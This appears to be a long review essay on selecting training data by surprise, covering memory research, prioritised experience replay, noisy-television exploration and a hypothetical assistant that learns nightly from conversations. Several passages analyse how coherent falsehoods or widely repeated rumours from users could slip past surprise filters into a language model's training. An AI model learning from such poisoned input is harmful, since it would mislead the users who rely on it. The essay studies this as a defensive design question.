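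Raza and colleagues do mention earlier successes. In one study, schoolchildren remembered a story better if they had an unusual lesson an hour before or after hearing it, but not if the gap was four hours. Together, the human results suggest that the effect is real in some settings but small, hard to reproduce, and much less certain than in rodents.

There is firmer evidence that rewards affect which memories last, and that the effect takes time to appear. Braun, Wimmer and Shohamy (2018), in *Retroactive and graded prioritization of memory by reward*, had people explore mazes in which they passed neutral objects on the way to a reward. People remembered the objects closest to the reward best, but only when tested 24 hours later. In *Prioritizing Detailed Item Memories Through Post-Encoding Motivation Requires Consolidation*, giving people a reason to remember something they had already seen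 likewise made no difference when they were tested immediately.

A reward isn't necessarily a surprise. Rouhani, Norman and Niv studied surprise more directly in *Dissociable effects of surprising rewards on learning and memory* (2018) and found that people were better at recognising items that had come with larger reward prediction errors, whether the reward was better or worse than expected. This is the closest human parallel to a machine that selects experiences by the size of its TD error.

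### Gain multiplied by need

Even if surprise helps memories last, it may be a poor guide to which ones are worth replaying. Mattar and Daw proposed that the value of replaying a memory is the product of two quantities, which they call gain and need:

$$\text{priority} = \text{gain} \times \text{need}$$

Gain is how much better the animal or machine would do each time it returned to a situation because of what it learned from the replay. *Exploring replay* explains that gain depends on whether the replay changes behaviour. If someone's favourite café turns out to be even better than they thought, the visit is surprising, but the gain may be zero because they would have gone back anyway.

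Need is how often the situation is likely to come up again, with distant visits counting for less. Yuan and Mattar (2021), in *Improving Experience Replay with Successor Representation*, in effect add up the chances of being in that situation at each future step:

$$\text{need}(m \mid c) = \sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^{k} \, \Pr(\text{in } m \text{ after } k \text{ steps} \mid \text{now in } c)$$

Here $c$ is the current situation, $m$ is the remembered one, and $\gamma$ is the discount from the formula for TD error.

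For example, a driver on holiday discovers that a landslide has blocked a mountain road. The same driver later finds a back street that makes the trip to work slightly faster. With invented numbers, the two memories compare like this:

| Memory | Minutes saved per visit (gain) | Expected future visits (need) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked mountain road | 60 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| Quicker back street | 2 | 100 | 200 |

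The landslide was much more surprising, but the driver will almost certainly never use that road again, so a rule based on surprise alone would replay the wrong memory. Yuan and Mattar make the same criticism of prioritised replay, which uses TD error in place of gain and ignores need. They found that including need sped up learning in a simple maze and improved results in a selection of Atari games.

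Rare events can still rank high if enough depends on them. If knowing about the landslide would save the driver the equivalent of 100,000 minutes, its priority would be 1,000 even with a need of 0.01. The gain is hard to work out because a learner can't know exactly how a replay will change its behaviour until it has done the replay. The formula defines which memories would be best to replay, but a brain or a machine would need a way to estimate this with less computation.

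Replay in people seems to do more than prepare for likely situations. In *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that before a choice, people replayed possible future paths more when planning was more useful, as the theory would suggest. After learning the result, however, they replayed more of the paths they had visited less often recently. The researchers interpret this as a way to preserve memories that might otherwise fade. A rule that replayed only what was likely to be needed soon could neglect these memories.

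### Why people over-remember extremes

People also give too much weight to the best and worst outcomes they have experienced. In *Extreme outcomes sway risky decisions from experience* (2014), Ludvig, Madan and Spetch had people learn by trial and error how many points different doors on a screen gave or took away. One door always gave 20 points, while another gave either 0 or 40 with equal probability. A second pair of doors took away the same amounts. In each pair the safe and risky doors were equally good on average, but people gambled more often when they could win points than when they could lose them. This makes sense if the best and worst outcomes, winning 40 and losing 40, stood out most.

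Memory tests support that explanation. In *Remembering the best and worst of times* (2014), Madan, Ludvig and Spetch found that extreme outcomes were more likely to come to mind first, and that people judged them more frequent than others that had occurred equally often. People's memories were also related to how much they gambled.

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu argued that such a bias can be rational in *Overrepresentation of extreme events in decision making reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2018). People usually have time to think of only a few possible outcomes before they decide. If they thought of each outcome in proportion to its probability, they would usually miss the rare ones that matter most.

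Suppose a shortcut saves a minute on 99 trips out of 100, but on the other trip the traveller falls and loses 500 minutes. On average, taking the shortcut loses about four minutes per trip. Someone who recalls ten past trips at random has a 90 per cent chance of remembering no falls, and will probably conclude that the shortcut is a good idea. Someone whose memory is biased towards falls may overestimate the danger, but will more often make the right choice and avoid the shortcut.

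This defence depends on the stakes, which surprisal doesn't measure. A user's sentence saying that a printer "started singing" is very unlikely, but little depends on it. A conversation in which a user mentions chest pain in ordinary words may be much less surprising, even though far more is at stake. The argument also assumes that the extreme memories are true. If someone has invented the falls, recalling them more readily leads to worse decisions.

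### What carries over to machines

The most useful lesson for machines is probably that selection doesn't have to happen all at once. A brain can form a temporary trace of an ordinary event and keep the trace only if something later makes the event important. The assistant in the running example scores each conversation by itself and rejects 9,500 of them the same night. If a user returns the next day to report that an ordinary-looking answer was dangerously wrong, the earlier conversation can no longer affect training. Keeping conversations longer would avoid this, but it would mean storing more of what users say.

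The idea of need is also relevant to a shared assistant, though it is harder to apply. An animal's need concerns its own future, while the assistant has to estimate what thousands of different people will ask. Something one user needs every day may be irrelevant to everyone else, but training on it changes the assistant for all users.

The biological evidence offers less support for the surprise gate itself. Novelty helped rats remember a separate, mild shock, and the ripples in mice marked trials that were not known to differ in surprise. The study by Rouhani and colleagues comes closer to testing the gate, but it measured which items people recognised, not whether selecting by surprise improved their judgement. None of these experiments tested whether a memory was true or whether keeping it changed the learner's values. The animals also learned from events they experienced themselves, while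 a chat assistant often has only a stranger's account of what happened.

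## Does replaying surprising experience help reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning provides the most direct tests of learning from surprise, because researchers can train the same system twice and change only which experiences it replays. In 2015, prioritised replay roughly doubled how fast a system learned Atari video games. But in later tests, it was often no better than replaying experiences at random, and it can do much worse when a few rewards are extreme.

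### How prioritised replay works

The replay buffer holds transitions, each of which records the situation, action, reward and next situation for one step. Schaul and colleagues used an artificial task to show why it matters which transitions a system replays. The learner passes through a row of states, in each of which one of two actions ends the attempt, and it gets a reward only if it chooses correctly all the way to the end. With 16 states, the buffer held 131,070 transitions, and only one had a reward. Uniform replay, which draws every transition equally often, spent nearly all its time on failures. A learner that always replayed the transition with the largest TD error needed far fewer updates than one that used uniform replay.

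Always taking the largest error causes problems of its own, so the full algorithm is more complicated:

1. Store each new transition with the highest priority that any transition has had so far.
2. Draw a batch at random, with the chance of each transition rising with its priority raised to the power $\alpha$, as in the formula given earlier.
3. Compute the TD error of each transition in the batch and make the size of that error its new priority.
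4. Multiply each update by a correcting weight.

Giving new transitions top priority keeps the system from overlooking them. Schaul and colleagues noticed that under uniform replay, some transitions dropped out of the buffer before the system had ever replayed them.

Drawing transitions at random keeps the system from replaying only a few of them. The system updates a transition's priority only when it replays that transition, so a rule that always took the largest error might never return to one that had a small error at first. It would also keep replaying transitions whose errors were large only because of noise. The exponent $\alpha$ controls how strongly the draw favors large errors, and Schaul and colleagues set it to 0.6 in the version that uses the size of the error directly.

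The correcting weight, described earlier, offsets the uneven sampling. Without it, a rare outcome that the system often replays looks common, and in effect the learner minimises a different measure of error. The weight is

$$w_i = \left(\frac{1}{N \, P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

where $N$ is the number of items in the buffer and $P(i)$ is the chance of drawing item $i$. With $\beta$ at 1 the correction is complete. With $\beta$ at 0.4, where Schaul and colleagues started, an item that the system draws four times as often as uniform replay would gets a weight of 0.57, so it still has 2.3 times its proper influence. In practice they also divide all the weights by the largest one, so that the correction only ever shrinks an update.

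As a further protection, their Atari system, like the systems they compared it to, clipped rewards and TD errors to the range −1 to 1. They also tried a variant that used only the rank of each error, which should have handled outliers better. It performed about as well as the main version, and they suspect this is because clipping had already removed the outliers.

### The early gains

Schaul and colleagues added prioritised replay to DQN, a system that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each possible action. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 100, the median score over 49 games rose from 48 to 106, and scores improved in 41 of them. They also added it to Double DQN, a stronger system that is less prone to overestimating values. Its median over 57 games rose from 111 to 128, and it needed only 38 per cent of the training to match the final median of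 Double DQN without prioritised replay. These scores came from one training run per game.

In *Rainbow* (2017), Hessel, Modayil and colleagues combined prioritised replay with five other improvements to DQN, then removed them one at a time. The complete system beat the version without prioritised replay in 53 of 57 games, which is good evidence that prioritising helped that system. However, Rainbow predicts a distribution of possible returns and prioritises experiences by how far that distribution is from its target, so this did not test prioritising by TD error.

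### A chain of 50 states

Follow-up studies gave mixed results. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) tried to find out when prioritising helps, using a task that should suit it. The learner starts at the left end of a row of 50 states, moves one state left or right at each step, and gets a reward of 1 only when it reaches the right end. In one version, the moves are random and the learner only has to estimate each state's value.

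Suppose all the estimates start at zero. Only the last step, into the goal, has a TD error. Once the learner raises its estimate for the state next to the goal, the step into that state has an error too, and so on back along the row. A prioritised learner can replay the steps in that order, while a uniform one mostly draws steps that have no error yet and so don't change its estimates.

Panahi and colleagues compared uniform replay with three kinds of prioritised replay. The full version is the algorithm of Schaul and colleagues. The simple version draws transitions in proportion to TD error, without the exponent or the correcting weights. The expected-error version uses an estimate of the average TD error in each situation. They ran each method with the value estimates in a table, which has a separate entry for every state, and with a small neural network:

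| Task | Table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate values under random moves | All three prioritised versions beat uniform replay | A small lead at best, and the simple version's error rises sharply at first |
| Choose moves to reach the goal | Uniform replay beats the simple and expected-error versions and ties with the full one | No clear difference |

The early rise in error probably comes from the way a network generalises. All the states share the network's weights, so raising the estimate near the goal can raise it elsewhere too, whereas changing one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged. Each estimate is also used to compute the TD error of the step before it, so inflated estimates create new errors, which lead to more replay and can inflate the estimates further.

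To test this explanation, Panahi and colleagues computed the TD errors with an older copy of the network, which they refreshed only occasionally. When they refreshed it every 500 updates, the spike shrank. But this also slowed the spread of value back from the goal, which prioritising was meant to speed up, and left prioritised replay with only a minor advantage over uniform replay.

They tried two other fixes. Ordinary prioritised replay can draw the same surprising transition several times in one batch, so they prevented repeats. They also regularly recalculated the priorities of everything in the buffer, since most were out of date. Both changes could help the simple version when it used a table, but neither gave a clear benefit with a network.

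### Noisy rewards

Noise is an obvious suspect when TD error fails as a guide. Imagine a step that pays 0 or 2 with equal probability. The correct estimate is 1, and a learner that has found it will still be wrong by 1 every time, so the step's priority never falls. The expected-error version avoids this by using

$$p = \bigl|\,\mathbb{E}[\delta \mid s]\,\bigr|$$

the size of the average TD error $\delta$ in situation $s$. For the step in this example, errors of +1 and −1 cancel and the priority is zero. A second predictor learns the average as the system trains.

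Panahi and colleagues tested this by adding zero-mean noise to the final reward in the chain. The simple version did badly even after tuning, and the expected-error version did better. The full version also coped with the noise, and more reliably, which they attribute to its correcting weights and occasional uniform draws.

On four standard control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart, no version of prioritised replay learned faster than uniform replay over 100 runs, including the versions that handle noise. The expected-error versions did seem steadier in a grid world where falling off a cliff brings a large penalty, while performance with uniform replay sometimes collapsed, even late in training. Panahi and colleagues conclude that noise doesn't explain why uniform replay is so hard to beat.

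*Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* reports a more encouraging result with a method that preferentially replays transitions whose uncertainty further learning could reduce. On 57 Atari games, with three runs of each, the method had a higher median score than an otherwise identical system that used TD error. This suggests that a better signal can help on some tasks, but it is also evidence against using TD error as the signal.

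### When the choice of experiences matters

*When Does Non-Uniform Replay Matter in Reinforcement Learning?* (Korniak, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain why the results differ so much. The study found that the rule for choosing which experiences to replay has a larger effect when the system does little replay for each new experience. With a lot of replay, the rule makes little difference because even uniform sampling covers the useful transitions many times.

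Even where replay was scarce, a rule that simply favoured recent experience did better than prioritised replay. On 29 simulated humanoid tasks, prioritised replay performed about as well as uniform replay. When one system learned 20 such tasks together, prioritised replay gave modest gains but needed much more computation. Compared with uniform replay, favouring recent experience improved average performance over training by 14.1 per cent in the first case and 12.9 per cent in the second.

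Korniak and colleagues also found that concentrating replay on too few items can hurt performance. They compared rules that favoured recent experience to the same degree on average but spread their draws differently. The rule with the widest spread beat uniform replay by 12.9 per cent, while the narrowest fell 41.4 per cent below it. The narrow rule did much better with other settings, so the 41.4 per cent shortfall reflects one extreme configuration.

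The assistant in the running example is an extreme case on both counts, because it trains on 500 conversations a night and never on the other 9,500. If the same pattern holds for language models, the rule it uses to choose those 500 should have a large effect, good or bad.

### Rare, extreme rewards

*Correcting Within-Group Self-Selection Bias in Prioritized Replay* (Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof, 2026) provides the clearest recent evidence of harm. One of its tests has two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 2. The risky action gives a reward of 100 once in every hundred tries and otherwise nothing, so its average reward is 1.

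Suppose the learner already has the right estimates, and its buffer holds 100 risky tries with one win. The win has an error of 99 and each loss an error of 1. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, the win makes up nearly 14 per cent of the draws from these tries. The average payoff that the learner replays is therefore almost 14 instead of 1, and the risky action looks much better than the safe one. Correcting weights with $\beta$ at 0.4 lower the average to about 5, and only full correction, with $\beta$ at 1, brings it back to 1.

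The experiment showed the same problem. When $\beta$ rose gradually towards 1, the prioritised learner eventually chose the safe action, but its average payoff over training was 1.59, compared with 1.97 for uniform replay. Miró López-Feliu and van Hoof also built a corrected method that uses surprise to choose a situation and action, then draws at random from all recorded outcomes of that action. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.4, ordinary prioritised replay fell about 0.95 behind this method, nearly the whole difference between the two actions. The gap disappeared when $\beta$ was fixed at 1.

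They then tested the methods on five simplified Atari games. During training they cut 2 per cent of the positive rewards by 30 points and raised the rest slightly, so that the average stayed the same. They measured performance in the unaltered games. These are the average scores over training:

| Game | Uniform | Prioritised | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 22.1 | 6.7 | 22.8 |
| Breakout | 13.7 | 14.7 | 14.6 |
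| Freeway | 49.1 | 1.8 | 38.6 |
| Seaquest | 26.7 | 2.1 | 25.1 |
| Space Invaders | 73.9 | 19.6 | 75.6 |

Prioritised replay did far worse than uniform replay in four of the five games. The corrected method recovered most of the loss, but it rarely improved on uniform replay and was clearly worse in Freeway. The researchers had chosen each method's learning rate on the unaltered games, so more tuning might have narrowed the gaps. Still, the results suggest that the original Atari success may have depended partly on clipping, which would have reduced a penalty of about 30 points to 1 and so prevented surprises this large.

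### Better signals than TD error

Prioritised replay can still beat uniform replay by a wide margin. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), it raised the success rate from 0.20 to 0.76 on a task of finding a key and opening a door, and from 0.44 to 0.62 on another. Priorities from a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, reached 1.00 and 0.88. Combining the two methods gave 0.94 on the second task and no further gain on the first. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) treats the choice between uniform and prioritised sampling as a setting to tune for each task, at least for the network that estimates values.

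The recent test closest to a chat assistant is *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026), which used reinforcement learning to improve a language model's answers to maths problems. It gave priority to problems the model solved on some attempts and failed on others. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all earn the same reward, and the model gets no indication of which attempt was better. Over the reported 250 training steps, the method almost always beat uniform sampling on two sets of test problems. Short runs beyond that point showed little further improvement. The method's priority is closer to uncertainty than to surprise, since it favours problems whose outcome is in doubt.

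### From games to a deployed language model

These studies measured the accuracy of value estimates, or scores on games and other tasks. None examined whether a system's values had changed, and the researchers set the rewards throughout. The results show that choosing which experiences to replay can affect what a system does as well as what it predicts. In Freeway, the uniform and prioritised learners trained under the same rules, with the same average rewards, and one played far worse. But that is a loss of skill, and it would take a different kind of test to find out whether a similar distortion could make an assistant less honest or more suspicious.

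The benefits may not carry over to language models either. In the chain, TD error helped because it directed updates from the reward back to the steps before it. Surprisal isn't tied to reward in this way, so a conversation can score high for an odd turn of phrase even if nothing in it would help the assistant do better. SuRe's small gains are therefore a better guide than the large Atari gains to how much surprisal can help a language model.

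A gate also rules out the correction that worked best in these tests. That correction divides by each item's chance of selection, so it works only if every item has some chance of being selected. The conversations that the assistant's gate rejects have no chance, and reweighting the 500 it accepts can't replace what the assistant would have learned from the rejected ones.

A small experiment by Schaul and colleagues gives more support to replaying surprising examples. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after removing 99 per cent of the examples of 0 to 4. Sampling examples more often when the network's error on them was larger, without correcting for the uneven sampling, worked nearly as well as counting each example of the rare digits 100 times. The rare digits were important because the test included all ten digits in their normal proportions, and sampling by error picked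 them out. But these examples were genuine digits with reliable labels, whereas an assistant can't be sure that the unusual things people tell it are genuine or reliable.

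## Can surprise tell a discovery from noise or falsehood?

A genuine discovery, a random string of characters and an invented fact can all get the same surprise score, so a learner that selects by surprise needs another way to separate them. Researchers have made good progress in filtering out randomness. Falsehood is harder to filter out, because a model can learn a consistent lie the same way it learns a truth.

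### Ignorance and randomness

Some prediction error comes from ignorance. A model that has seen little Faroese predicts it badly, and more reading would help. Other error comes from randomness, and remains however much the model learns. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) defines the usual terms. Epistemic uncertainty is what more data could reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty is what would remain even with infinite data. The corresponding errors are called reducible and irreducible.

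For surprisal, the two parts add up exactly on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log q(x)] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

$p$ gives the true probabilities and $q$ the model's. $H(p)$ is the average surprisal a perfect model would still have, and the KL term is the average surprisal added by the model's errors. Suppose a model assigns a fair coin a 90 per cent chance of landing heads. Its average surprisal is 1.20, of which 0.69 comes from the coin and 0.51 from the model's error. Learning from more tosses can remove only the 0.51. But the model receives one toss at a time, and the surprisal of that toss doesn't show how much of it learning could remove.

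Conversations contain a lot of irreducible error. An assistant can't predict a user's order number or the name of their dog, and training on other people's won't help. The dog's name isn't random, but the assistant lacks the information to predict it. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) point out in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that missing information, or a model too weak to find the pattern, causes the same problem as true randomness.

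### The noisy television

Research on curiosity offers the best-known example of this problem. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning system for visiting situations it predicts badly, so that it would explore. If such a system comes across a television showing static, it may watch forever, because it can't predict any of the frames. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) notes that leaves moving in a breeze could have the same effect.

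Burda and colleagues built a version of this trap. Their simulated agent had to cross a maze of nine rooms to reach a reward, which it usually found with curiosity and never found without it. When they added a television and let the agent change the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal reliably after much longer training.

A cleaner test appears in *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026). An agent moves around a grid of 900 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In half the cells the pattern never changes, and in the other half it is random at every visit. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well the agent's model predicted the fixed patterns. These are the average errors over five runs, where lower is better:

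| What earned the agent a reward | Error on fixed patterns |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| The drop in error after one training step | 2.94 |
| Nothing (random moves) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus an estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise level | 1.74 |

A model that gave every pixel a 50 per cent chance of being black would have an error of 7.07. The agent that pursued prediction error therefore ended up with no useful model of the fixed patterns, which it had stopped visiting within the first few thousand steps.

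Users may give the invented assistant plenty of noise, even though it doesn't seek any out. Pasted serial numbers and encryption keys have high surprisal, so conversations full of them could take many of the night's 500 places.

### Autolearn's test with false passages

Training on noise is wasteful, but a model can learn a falsehood. The most direct evidence on whether surprisal separates falsehoods from discoveries comes from Choi's tests of Autolearn, which used 60 science passages. Twenty covered things the model already knew, 20 reported real discoveries made after its training, and 20 contained plausible falsehoods, such as a swapped mechanism, an exaggerated number or an invented phenomenon.

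Autolearn flagged all 40 unfamiliar passages and none of the familiar ones. Average surprisal differed by 3.52 standard deviations (Cohen's d) between the familiar and unfamiliar passages, but by only 0.12 between the novel and corrupt ones. If the scores follow bell curves, someone who used them to guess which of two passages, one novel and one corrupt, was false would be right about 53 per cent of the time.

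Choi's result shows that a false passage can match a true one in surprisal closely enough to make the score useless for telling them apart. It doesn't show that falsehoods in general look like discoveries, because Choi designed the corrupt passages to be hard to distinguish by surprisal. A clumsily invented passage might well score higher.

Choi added Autolearn's self-questioning check for this reason. It works like this:

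1. The model writes questions and answers about the passage, with more questions for a more surprising passage. Some cover background facts, some test each causal step, and some ask what else would follow if the passage were true.
2. The model judges, without the passage in view, whether each answer fits what it already knows.
3. A failure on a causal step or a consequence ends the chain. A failure on a background fact does not.
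4. The model trains on the answers that passed and on the passage itself. If the chain ended early, it also trains on a note recording its doubt.

Of the novel passages, 14 out of 20 (70 per cent) passed the whole chain, as did 13 of the 19 corrupt passages (68 per cent). Choi left out one corrupt passage because it overlapped with a familiar topic. If half of all flagged passages were false, passing the chain would raise the probability that a passage was true from 50 to about 51 per cent. With so few passages, a moderately useful check could have produced the same result by chance. The check was also unstable, since one chemistry passage passed one of two questions in one run and all 18 in another.

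The check also let every flagged passage, including all 20 corrupt ones, supply some training material. Choi intended a setting in the training algorithm to weaken the effect of passages that failed early, but turning it off made no detectable difference.

Even so, the model didn't clearly learn the falsehoods. It answered 42.1 per cent of questions about the corrupt claims correctly before training and between 42.1 and 52.6 per cent afterwards, depending on how fast it learned. Ordinary fine-tuning on the raw passages gave between 36.8 and 47.4 per cent. These percentages fit a test of 19 questions, where one answer is worth about five points, so the differences are slight. The model did learn some of the true material. Its chance of naming the right substance in a question about graphene rose from 6 to 54 per cent. So a false passage can get into training without changing the model's answers,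 at least after one to three passes through the material.

### Why a consistent falsehood is hard to catch

A self-check compares a claim with what the model already believes. Those beliefs neither confirm nor rule out a discovery or a carefully made falsehood. According to Choi, the hardest case is a passage in which every step is correct but the conclusion is false. For example, a passage might say that a drug lowers a certain hormone, that the hormone raises blood pressure, and that the drug therefore prevents strokes. The model could confirm both steps even if trials had found no effect on strokes. A model that already has a false belief will also approve new errors that agree with it.

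A stricter check can also reject real discoveries, because some of them contradict what people believed before. Doctors once blamed stress and acid for most stomach ulcers, and a model trained on their textbooks might have rejected the finding that bacteria cause many of them.

The model's own confidence is not a reliable guide either. In Mouchon's experiment with taught and untaught concepts, the probability the language model assigned to knowing a concept had an AUROC of 0.292, which is worse than guessing. The model was as confident about invented concepts as about real ones.

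Models also see correct statements in training, which might help them tell true statements from false ones. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small language models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the correct solution's share of the total probability that the model gave to that solution and to every wrong solution the experiment could have generated. A model that only copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50 per cent.

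When the errors were random, the correct solution's share was 59.0 per cent in a model with 86 million weights. When one false rule produced all the errors of a given type, the share was 48.8 per cent, and it fell below 50 per cent only because the wrong solutions were shorter. Larger models, with up to 3 billion weights, showed the same pattern, with shares of 54.5 to 56.8 per cent for random errors and 49.3 to 50.7 per cent for consistent ones. The one exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. The correct solution's share was then 55.6 per cent, and Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this.

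When the errors were consistent, frequency mattered most. The model preferred the wrong solution in 72 per cent of pairs when wrong solutions outnumbered correct ones by 60 to 40, and in 90 per cent when the ratio was 80 to 20. Krestnikov makes no claim about commercial models, which are far larger and have already been trained on a great deal of correct mathematics.

If frequency has a similar effect in a deployed learner, a surprise gate could make matters worse by tending to reject familiar truths as unsurprising. Suppose the truth about something appears in 100 conversations in a day and the same falsehood about it appears in 10. If the gate accepts one of the 100 and five of the 10, the falsehood outnumbers the truth by five to one in that night's training.

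### Bayesian surprise

Several methods try to score only what learning can change. Like the expected-error priorities used in replay, they were developed mainly to deal with noise.

Sun, Calandriello and colleagues (2022), in *Information-Theoretic Online Memory Selection for Continual Learning*, rewrite Bayesian surprise, or the change in the learner's beliefs, in a form that shows why it filters noise:

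$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\theta \mid x) \,\|\, p(\theta)\big) = -\log p(x) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid x)}\big[-\log p(x \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the explanations the learner is considering. The first term on the right is the surprisal of the observation $x$, and the second is the average surprisal that remains after the learner updates its beliefs. For pure noise, such as tosses of a coin known to be fair, the two terms cancel.

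A lie can have high Bayesian surprise. Imagine a learner that gives a herbal remedy a 10 per cent chance of working. It expects a user to report success 80 per cent of the time if the remedy works and 20 per cent of the time if it doesn't. One report of success raises its belief to 31 per cent, a Bayesian surprise of 0.16, whether or not the user is honest. If the learner knew that this user praised every remedy, it would expect the same report whether or not the remedy worked, and the Bayesian surprise would be zero. The measure can therefore filter lies only if the learner knows roughly how reliable each source is. Ordinary training of a language model doesn't keep track of how reliable sources are or how probable each explanation is.

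### Learning progress

Learning progress is the fall in prediction error as the learner trains. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes it as the first proposed solution to the noisy television problem. The simple version compares the error on one item before and after a single training step. It did worse than random moves in the grid because one sample of a random pattern is a poor estimate of the pattern's average.

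Newer methods train a second network to supply a steadier comparison. Hou and colleagues' network estimates the error that the previous version of the model would have made. Bhaskara and Wang's estimates the error that will still be there at the end of training:

$$r = e_{\text{now}} - \hat{e}_{\text{final}}$$

An item gets a high score if its error is large now but is expected to end up small, while static gets a score near zero. The second network only has to learn how hard something is to predict, which is easier than predicting it. In the grid, its estimate for the random cells came within 5 per cent of the true noise level by step 400.

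A coherent lie passes this test easily, because a model that learns the lie gets better at predicting it. Language models can also memorise text. When Choi fine-tuned a model on the raw novel passages, their average surprisal fell from 2.19 to 0.62 in a single pass, mostly because the model had memorised the wording. A serial number could show the same kind of progress if the system tested the model on the text it had just trained on. Testing on a paraphrase would help separate memorised wording from wider learning, but a lie can pass that test too, just as a true claim can.

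### Reducible loss on held-out data

Another approach asks whether other data support an item. In *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022), a small model first trains on held-out data, a set of examples that the main model doesn't train on. The system then scores each new example by the difference between two losses, or prediction errors:

$$\text{reducible loss} = L_{\text{main model}} - L_{\text{held-out model}}$$

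Selection by reducible loss works well against random mistakes. Mindermann and colleagues gave random labels to 10 per cent of the images in a standard set of small photographs. Wrong labels have high loss, so a network trained on the examples with the highest loss reached an accuracy of only 28 per cent. Uniform sampling reached 85 per cent, and selection by reducible loss reached 91 per cent. On a million clothing images from the web, the method took two passes through the data to match the best accuracy that uniform sampling reached in 50.

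Other researchers have used reducible loss to set replay priorities, in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* (2022), and to choose text for training language models, in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining* (2023). With invented values for average surprisal, an assistant might score text like this:

| Text | Assistant | Held-out model | Reducible loss |
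|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fact | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random serial number | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| New claim, common in the held-out data | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| New claim, absent from the held-out data | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

The method doesn't measure truth, so which falsehoods it selects depends on the held-out data. Mindermann and colleagues draw theirs from the same source as the training data. If a developer did this with conversations, the method would reject a claim that one user made up but select a rumour that thousands of users repeated. Vetted reference works would make a better held-out set for stopping rumours, but the method would then also reject any discovery too recent to appear in them. Mindermann and colleagues similarly suggest using an unbiased held-out set to counteract biased training data, but leave this for others to investigate.

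### The learnability test in InfoRS

InfoRS, the memory system that Sun and colleagues designed, combines surprise with a test of whether a new item fits what the memory already holds. For an item with the answer $y$, the score is

$$-\log p(y \mid M) + \eta \log p(y \mid y, M)$$

where $M$ is the memory. The first term is the item's surprisal. The second, learnability, is high if the system would predict the answer well once it had learned the item, and $\eta$ sets how much this counts. A small statistical model attached to the main network does the calculation cheaply. Items that score well compared with earlier ones then enter a random draw for places in the memory.

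Unlike SuRe, InfoRS doesn't need to know where one task ends and another begins. In tests on images, it did about as well as reservoir sampling when all tasks had the same amount of training, and better when one task had up to 30 times as much as the others. Sun and colleagues also found that a simpler version of the system stored many outliers without the learnability term but avoided them with it.

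The test catches a false item that conflicts with well-established knowledge, but it is much weaker on unfamiliar topics. Suppose a learner knows the temperature in one town to within about 0.3 degrees and in another only to within 3, and thermometers are typically off by about 1 degree. It then receives a false reading from each town, 7 degrees above its estimate. Both readings fall outside the range where it expects 95 per cent of readings. For the first town, learning the reading moves the estimate by only 0.6 degrees, so the reading still doesn't fit and its learnability is low. For the second town, the estimate moves by 6.3 degrees, and the false reading now looks reasonable. A true reading of the same size would produce exactly the same score, so the learner would need outside evidence, such as a second thermometer in the town, to tell that the reading was false.

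## Does selecting surprising cases favour outliers?

A deployed learner that selects training cases by surprise can learn something false even if everything users tell it is true, because selection changes how common each kind of case is in training. Outliers, which are cases far from most of the data, tend to be surprising, so they are overrepresented. For prioritised replay, a short calculation gives the size of the resulting error.

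### An equivalent loss

A learner trains by reducing a loss, a number that measures how bad its errors are. The usual loss for predicting a quantity is squared error, which counts an error of 2 four times as heavily as an error of 1. *An Equivalence between Loss Functions and Non-Uniform Sampling in Experience Replay* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2020) proved that prioritised replay has the same average effect as drawing examples evenly with a different loss.

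Write the loss for an error $\delta$ as $\frac{1}{\tau}|\delta|^{\tau}$. A power $\tau$ of 2 gives squared error, and a power of 1 gives absolute error. How hard an example pushes the prediction, on average, depends on three factors:

1. The gradient of the loss has size $|\delta|^{\tau-1}$.
2. Prioritised replay draws the example with a chance proportional to $|\delta|^{\alpha}$.
3. The correcting weight multiplies the push by an amount proportional to $|\delta|^{-\alpha\beta}$.

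Multiplying them gives

$$|\delta|^{\tau-1}\cdot|\delta|^{\alpha}\cdot|\delta|^{-\alpha\beta} = |\delta|^{(\tau+\alpha-\alpha\beta)-1}$$

Up to a constant shared by all examples, this is the gradient of a loss with power $\tau+\alpha-\alpha\beta$. For squared error, $\tau=2$, so the power is $2+\alpha(1-\beta)$. When the system prioritises, the power is above 2 unless the correction is full, which brings it back to 2.

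With $\alpha$ at 1 and no correction, prioritized sampling with squared error is equivalent, on average, to uniform sampling with cubic error. Pan, Mei and colleagues (2020) also proved this case in *Understanding and Mitigating the Limitations of Prioritized Experience Replay* and tested it by training small networks both ways. The learning curves became more alike as the batches grew, as expected if the average update is the same.

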